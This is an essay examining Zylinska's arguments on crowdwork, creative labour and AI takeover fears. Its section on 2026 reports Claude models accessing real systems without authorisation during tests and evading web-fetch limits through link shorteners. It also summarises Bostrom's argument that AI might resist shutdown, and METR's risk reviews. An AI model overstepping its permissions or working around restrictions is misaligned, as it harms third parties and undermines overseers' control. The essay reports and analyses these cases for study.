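These measures would help different people. A well-funded art school protects poets and professors but does nothing for crowdworkers who check images. Public-spirited institutions don't necessarily treat crowdworkers better than companies do, since academics built ImageNet and researchers regularly used MTurk. Regulation could do more for crowdworkers, but Zylinska doesn't say whether she wants a minimum price per task, a right to appeal rejections or a change in employment status. The EU's Platform Work Directive is more specific than she is about employment status.

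Zylinska belongs to the Creative AI Lab, a collaboration between King's College London and Serpentine Galleries. In *After AI Art*, she endorses the Lab's call to judge creative AI by values other than efficiency or profit, and to credit people in technical roles. The Lab also wants alliances between museums, universities, charities and technology companies, so her own affiliation shows how hard it is to keep art and those companies apart. The alliances could run into the sponsorship problem she described in 2020, depending on who funds them and who makes the decisions.

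### Hidden labour and disappearing labour

In *After AI Art*, Zylinska extends the argument to creative workers whom generative AI is replacing, and sets their "disappearing" labour beside the hidden labour of people who run and safeguard AI systems. By then, programs such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion could make a picture from a written description, and similar tools had reached script writing, stage design, music and acting. Zylinska dismisses the idea that only humans can put true feeling into art, but she considers the worry about livelihoods legitimate. She also thinks the promise of more art, made faster, devalues art as a pastime and turns it into a career with only a few winners.

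Zylinska raises two complaints with Vertedor about how image generators can harm illustrators. A developer can train a generator on an illustrator's pictures without asking or paying her, and a client can then use the generator instead of commissioning her.

Zylinska doesn't discuss how the interests of the two groups can conflict. Somebody who rates a generator's pictures is paid to help improve it, and as it improves, the illustrator is likely to receive fewer commissions. Higher pay for the rater or transparency about the rater's work wouldn't help the illustrator, but both of them might gain if developers had to pay for everything that goes into a model.

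Some artists do both kinds of work themselves. Zylinska cites *AI and the Arts* (2022), an Oxford Internet Institute report based on interviews, in which artists described cramps from taking huge numbers of photographs for their datasets and tired eyes from sorting through large numbers of outputs. This is roughly the work crowdworkers do for strangers, except that the artists did it for their own projects and under their own names.

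### "We are all MTurks"

Zylinska has used one slogan with two meanings. In *AI Art*, she writes that "we are all MTurks in Jeff Bezos' or Mark Zuckerberg's digital factories" just after remarking that people now watch each other online as well as being watched by companies. There the slogan is about data. When she repeats it to Celis and Ortuzar Kunstmann, she applies it to work: the factories belong to Amazon, Microsoft and Zoom, and she goes on to talk about middle-class workers who could be replaced by somebody cheaper.

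Grouping crowdworkers with professors and Facebook users hides large differences between them. An MTurk worker on $2 an hour got nothing for rejected work, while a salaried professor is still paid when a journal rejects her article. A Facebook user earns nothing from posting, but she can leave without losing income. The professor may even be the one commissioning the crowdwork, as Zylinska was.

Zylinska partly answers this in the same interview, where she says that for many people corona-capitalism only worsened precarious conditions they had long lived with. She also says that an apocalypse reaches different groups at different times and in different forms, and that many have already been through one. If she applied that principle to work, she would have to drop the slogan. In *The Perception Machine*, she also reports Leif Weatherby's objection that Zuboff's image of one all-consuming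 surveillance machine is too total for infrastructures that are really dispersed and uneven. The objection applies equally well to the image of Bezos's and Zuckerberg's factories.

Researchers who study this labour directly tend to distinguish between kinds of work and worker. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, in *Ghost Work* (2019), distinguish even among people on the same platform. Many try a few tasks and leave, others work regularly, and a small "always-on" group does most of the work. Antonio Casilli comes closer to Zylinska in *Waiting for Robots* (2025), because he counts the use of social media as labour, but he separates it from microwork and from driving or delivering for an app. James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, in *Feeding the Machine* (2024), give a data annotator, an engineer, an artist and a warehouse worker a chapter each, and connect them through an "extraction machine"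 that profits from them all. This links the four, as Zylinska's slogan is meant to do, without implying that they have much the same job.

### Crowdwork as the future of most jobs

Zylinska gives no date for her forecast that most jobs will come to resemble crowdwork, so it can't be refuted yet, but some sign of it ought to be visible two decades after MTurk opened. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that independent contractors made up 7.4% of American workers in both February 2005 and July 2023. The survey counts only people's main jobs, so it leaves out the driving of an office worker who works for Uber at weekends, but it should still show a change in the majority of careers. Even data labelling has moved towards firms that select their workers.

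A designer who loses her job to AI doesn't necessarily become a crowdworker. Such losses are also hard to count. A tally of layoffs that companies attribute to AI could be too high if companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low because it leaves out freelance illustrators who lose commissions. Heavy losses in creative work would support what Zylinska wrote in 2024 about disappearing labour, but not her earlier forecast about crowdwork.

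Scoring workers, as MTurk does, has also appeared in ordinary salaried jobs, however. By 2013 Hewlett-Packard was calculating the probability that each of its more than 300,000 workers would quit, and giving managers the result as a "Flight Risk" score. In *The Perception Machine*, Zylinska objects that such a score can turn people into "bad workers" before they have done anything. An approval rate on MTurk at least depended on work the person had submitted.

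## Present labour or future machine takeover

AI may already harm people, such as employees given a high "Flight Risk" score, but no AI system has seized power from humanity. Zylinska thinks people worry too much about such a takeover and too little about what AI already does to them. In the conclusion of *AI Art*, she describes stories in which AI breaks free and enslaves or exterminates everybody, and utopian ones in which it abolishes drudgery. She then writes that "it is not so much AI futures that should worry us" as the AI present. Her example is the constant harvesting of personal data, and she doesn't mention crowdworkers there.

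Crowdworkers appear in a similar remark at the end of her chapter on *View from the Window*. Some AI researchers fear a "breakout", in which a system escapes from the computers its makers use to contain it. Zylinska suggests that MTurk's workers might start "smashing their virtual windows" at any time, and jokingly offers this as a breakout, with trapped people in place of the trapped machine. Amazon closed the marketplace before any such revolt took place. The next chapter deals with a different fear, that robots will "take over" by replacing workers.

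Zylinska grants in chapter 3 of *AI Art* that intelligent machines may eventually threaten the human species. Early in *The Perception Machine*, she lists "Death by AI?" beside climate collapse, another pandemic and a planetary war. In *After AI Art*, she discusses the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and complains that governments and industry tend to offer "hype or horror stories". She finds play missing from these stories.

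Together, these passages suggest an argument that crowdwork matters more than machine takeover, though none states this outright. Takeover is speculation, while the harms of present AI are well documented. Stories about takeover set a united "us" against "them", which hides how some people profit from AI while others suffer. These stories also draw attention away from the people who are suffering now.

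### Climate change as the neglected danger

Zylinska says that AI research looks like displacement activity, the zoologists' term for something irrelevant that an animal does when torn between two urges, as when a bird stops in the middle of a fight to peck at the ground. In her view, the research is a way of avoiding the urgent matter of climate change. Rising seas threaten the Silicon Valley offices of Facebook and Google, while some of the area's entrepreneurs plan for life on Mars or in a New Zealand bunker.

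Her main example is the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark leads with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. She quotes Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) on the institute's founding meeting in 2014. The participants agreed to pay attention to biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change, but their first major goal was to help make AI-safety research mainstream. Tegmark argued that climate change might wreak havoc in fifty to two hundred years, whereas many experts expected AI to have a greater impact within decades, and perhaps to help with the climate too. Zylinska answers that climate change is already affecting life on Earth, while the threat from AI is "mainly speculation".

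Zylinska is right about the climate, and Tegmark seems complacent in the dates he gives. But a small organisation can reasonably choose a problem that few people work on over one that occupies thousands, and putting AI first doesn't mean ignoring the rest. The charge also treats two groups as one. Zylinska reports a chapter earlier that most AI researchers dismiss the fear of takeover, so they can hardly be using that fear to avoid thinking about the climate. She is guessing at their motives when she suggests that they find it more fun to keep playing their computer games.

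Zylinska first developed this argument in *The End of Man: A Feminist Counterapocalypse* (2018). She objects to investors and engineers who see extinction as a technical problem they can solve on behalf of "Man". In her interview with Celis and Ortuzar Kunstmann, she says the counter-apocalyptic theme links that book to *AI Art*, and she wants people to examine how race and gender shape stories about the end of the world. Her principle that an apocalypse doesn't reach everyone at once connects the argument to labour, since it can explain why a warning about humanity's future might seem remote to somebody earning $2 an hour.

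The same principle could apply to a takeover. If people lost control of AI gradually, those with the least bargaining power would probably suffer first. Extinction would be the exception, because it would eventually kill everyone.

### Tegmark and Bostrom in their own books

Zylinska gets Tegmark partly wrong. In chapter 2, she says he claims that worrying about advanced AI would distract from current research, and that engineers will have a solution ready by the time it arrives. Yet the goal she quotes in chapter 3 was to promote research into this worry. She may have confused his view with that of two groups he argues against in *Life 3.0*, the digital utopians and the techno-sceptics, who agree on little except that nobody needs to worry. Tegmark himself belongs to what he calls the beneficial-AI movement, which holds that the safety problems may take decades to solve and that work on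 them should therefore start now.

*Life 3.0* also opens with a story that would have suited Zylinska's book well. A company's secret team builds a superhuman AI and makes its first money by having the AI complete tasks on Mechanical Turk. The profits pay for larger ventures, until the team controls the world. This takeover story makes clear who profits, but the workers whom the AI undercuts play little part in it.

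Her summary of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is more accurate. Bostrom finds the popular idea of a "singularity" vague and techno-utopian, but thinks that machines might pass human intelligence and keep improving rapidly. She leaves out his reasoning, though. Bostrom argues that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very capable system might pursue almost any aim, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Nearly every aim is easier to achieve with more resources and harder if the system is switched off, so a powerful enough system might resist control even if it had no hatred of people.

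This argument may fail, for instance if developers learn to give their systems reliably limited aims. But it doesn't depend on an "us" that existed before technology, so Zylinska's belief that humans and tools developed together doesn't weaken it. Her complaint about "them" and "us" works better against HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which she also mentions.

### What AI systems did in 2026

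In 2020, Zylinska called the threat of a machine takeover speculative, partly because nobody had built artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as a person across most tasks. Companies have since reported some failures of control that were previously only thought experiments.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened during tests of hacking ability that the same outside partner had built. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Anthropic found three of the cases in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts and found the fourth later. A search of some 481 million transcripts turned up no others as severe. OpenAI made a similar disclosure,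 according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added some milder cases. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and accessed data that a site had restricted to users with a token or a paid account. It also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal but has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

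None of these incidents comes close to a takeover, which would require a system that could hold on to power while people tried to stop it. In the hacking tests, Claude did roughly the task it was given, but to a real target. The October cases are more worrying in one respect, because Claude met a restriction and worked around it.

Outside reviewers for the evaluation organisation METR think the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low in mid-2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's case on misalignment, which means that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because its safeguards or training would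 prevent it. If so, the finding becomes less reassuring as the models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also rates the catastrophic risk as low, but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

The evidence for the forecasts of catastrophe is weaker than the evidence for the incidents. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, meaning a risk of human extinction or something comparable. A summary from the research institute Human-IST (2026) mentions "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims", including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. The journal accepted the review in November 2025, before Anthropic reported its incidents, but a misused web form wouldn't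 have supplied the missing evidence about tipping points. Zylinska's word "speculation" still fits the forecasts but no longer fits the whole subject, because AI systems that exceed their permissions are now a documented problem.

### Whether extinction stories distract people

Many critics share Zylinska's suspicion that dramatic stories draw attention away from duller problems. A humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* says that Tegmark's and Bostrom's books contain "wonderful stories" that make their subject easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

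Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines about existential risks, each with a short introduction. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

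The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and in the first experiment it rose slightly. All groups in the June experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. The most pressing worries were ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses.

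One result offers some support for Zylinska's view. In the May experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale than the control group did. After correction for the many tests, the difference just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). The larger June experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. So Hoes and Gilardi have good evidence against a strong distraction effect on readers, at least in the short term.

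The experiments don't test everything that critics mean by distraction. They measured readers' opinions after five headlines, but not the effects of years of news coverage or how research budgets and parliamentary time are allocated. Zylinska's own charge was that researchers and investors neglect the climate. The experiments included a question about the importance of other social issues, but the article concentrates on the ratings of AI. The pay of crowdworkers is not among the article's leading worries, although the participants came from Prolific and were doing crowdwork as they answered.

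Extinction may not compete strongly for public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigns built on existential risk have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. People become more concerned about harms that would affect them personally, such as losing a job. Zylinska could welcome this finding, but it undermines the claim that takeover stories keep people from caring about labour.

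### Certain harms and uncertain catastrophes

Suppose that takeover really is speculative and that underpaid crowdwork is a fact. It doesn't follow that crowdwork is the greater problem. The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The usual way to compare such risks is to multiply probability by loss:

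expected loss = *p* × *L*.

If *L* is the death of eight billion people, a 1% probability gives an expected loss of 80 million lives, and even a probability of one in 10,000 gives 800,000. A documented harm has a probability of 1, but its *L* may be far smaller.

Price illustrates the principle with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could damage the rubber seals in its booster rockets, but managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than one launch in 100,000, while engineers put the real risk at about one in 100, without a long series of launches to calculate it from. Price thinks anyone who wants to dismiss the danger from AI should have to be very sure, because a mistaken dismissal would do far more harm than a false alarm.

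One objection is that anyone could then demand anything by describing a large enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. In one survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, machine-learning researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for outcomes such as human extinction. Zylinska's side can answer that 5% is an opinion rather than a measured frequency, and that being skilled at building AI doesn't make someone an expert on how societies collapse. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, traces the field's bold predictions to vague basic assumptions and an entrepreneurial habit of faking it until you make it. This is a good reason to distrust the figure, but it doesn't show that the probability is zero.

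A better answer for her side is that how people should spend their efforts depends on how much of a danger they can remove, as well as on its size. A legislator can predict roughly what a minimum price per task would do for crowdworkers, but nobody can say how much, if at all, a given safety project reduces the chance of takeover. Someone can therefore work on labour first while admitting that takeover would be far worse. This supports her choice, but it doesn't show that everyone else should make the same one.

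It also matters who sets the agenda. *Nature* complained in a 2023 editorial that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price objects that this impugns the motives of scientists whose warnings deserve an answer. He is right that a warning can be true even if it suits the person who gives it. But governments have to decide whom to invite and what to discuss, and the guests Zylinska names at Bletchley Park include Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who all run AI companies. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redact any part of it. It did neither, but an evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish is in a weak position.

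### Rival causes or shared ones

Other critics make the comparison more bluntly than Zylinska. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that the letter ignored the actual harms of AI, and they listed the exploitation of workers first. Gebru, Adrienne Williams and Milagros Miceli had already argued in *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that support for workers' organisations should be central to AI ethics. These writers argue that talk of superhuman machines draws attention away from the companies responsible for present harm.

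On the other side, the forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that one worry about AI usually encourages others, citing Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that the debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh goes further, distinguishing a sudden, decisive catastrophe from an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken societies until they can no longer withstand a shock. On that view, some present harms are early stages of the future danger. Badly paid data work fits that description less obviously than disinformation does, because an economy can underpay people for a long time without collapsing.

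The stronger connection is corporate power. Amazon wrote the rules that let requesters refuse to pay, and Anthropic decides how much outsiders may learn about its models. Both cases also involve outsourcing, which makes it harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. Axios reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner left the hacking tests connected to the internet. A law could give independent inspectors access to AI companies and their contractors, and let them publish what they find about both the security of test systems and the wages of data workers.

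But the two causes can also conflict. In 2023 *Time* reported that a contractor for OpenAI had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to read and label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, to help the company build a filter for ChatGPT. The filter made ChatGPT safer for its users, but building it harmed the people who labelled the text. More safety work of this kind would mean more hidden labour, unless the companies that commission it also fund decent wages and psychological care.
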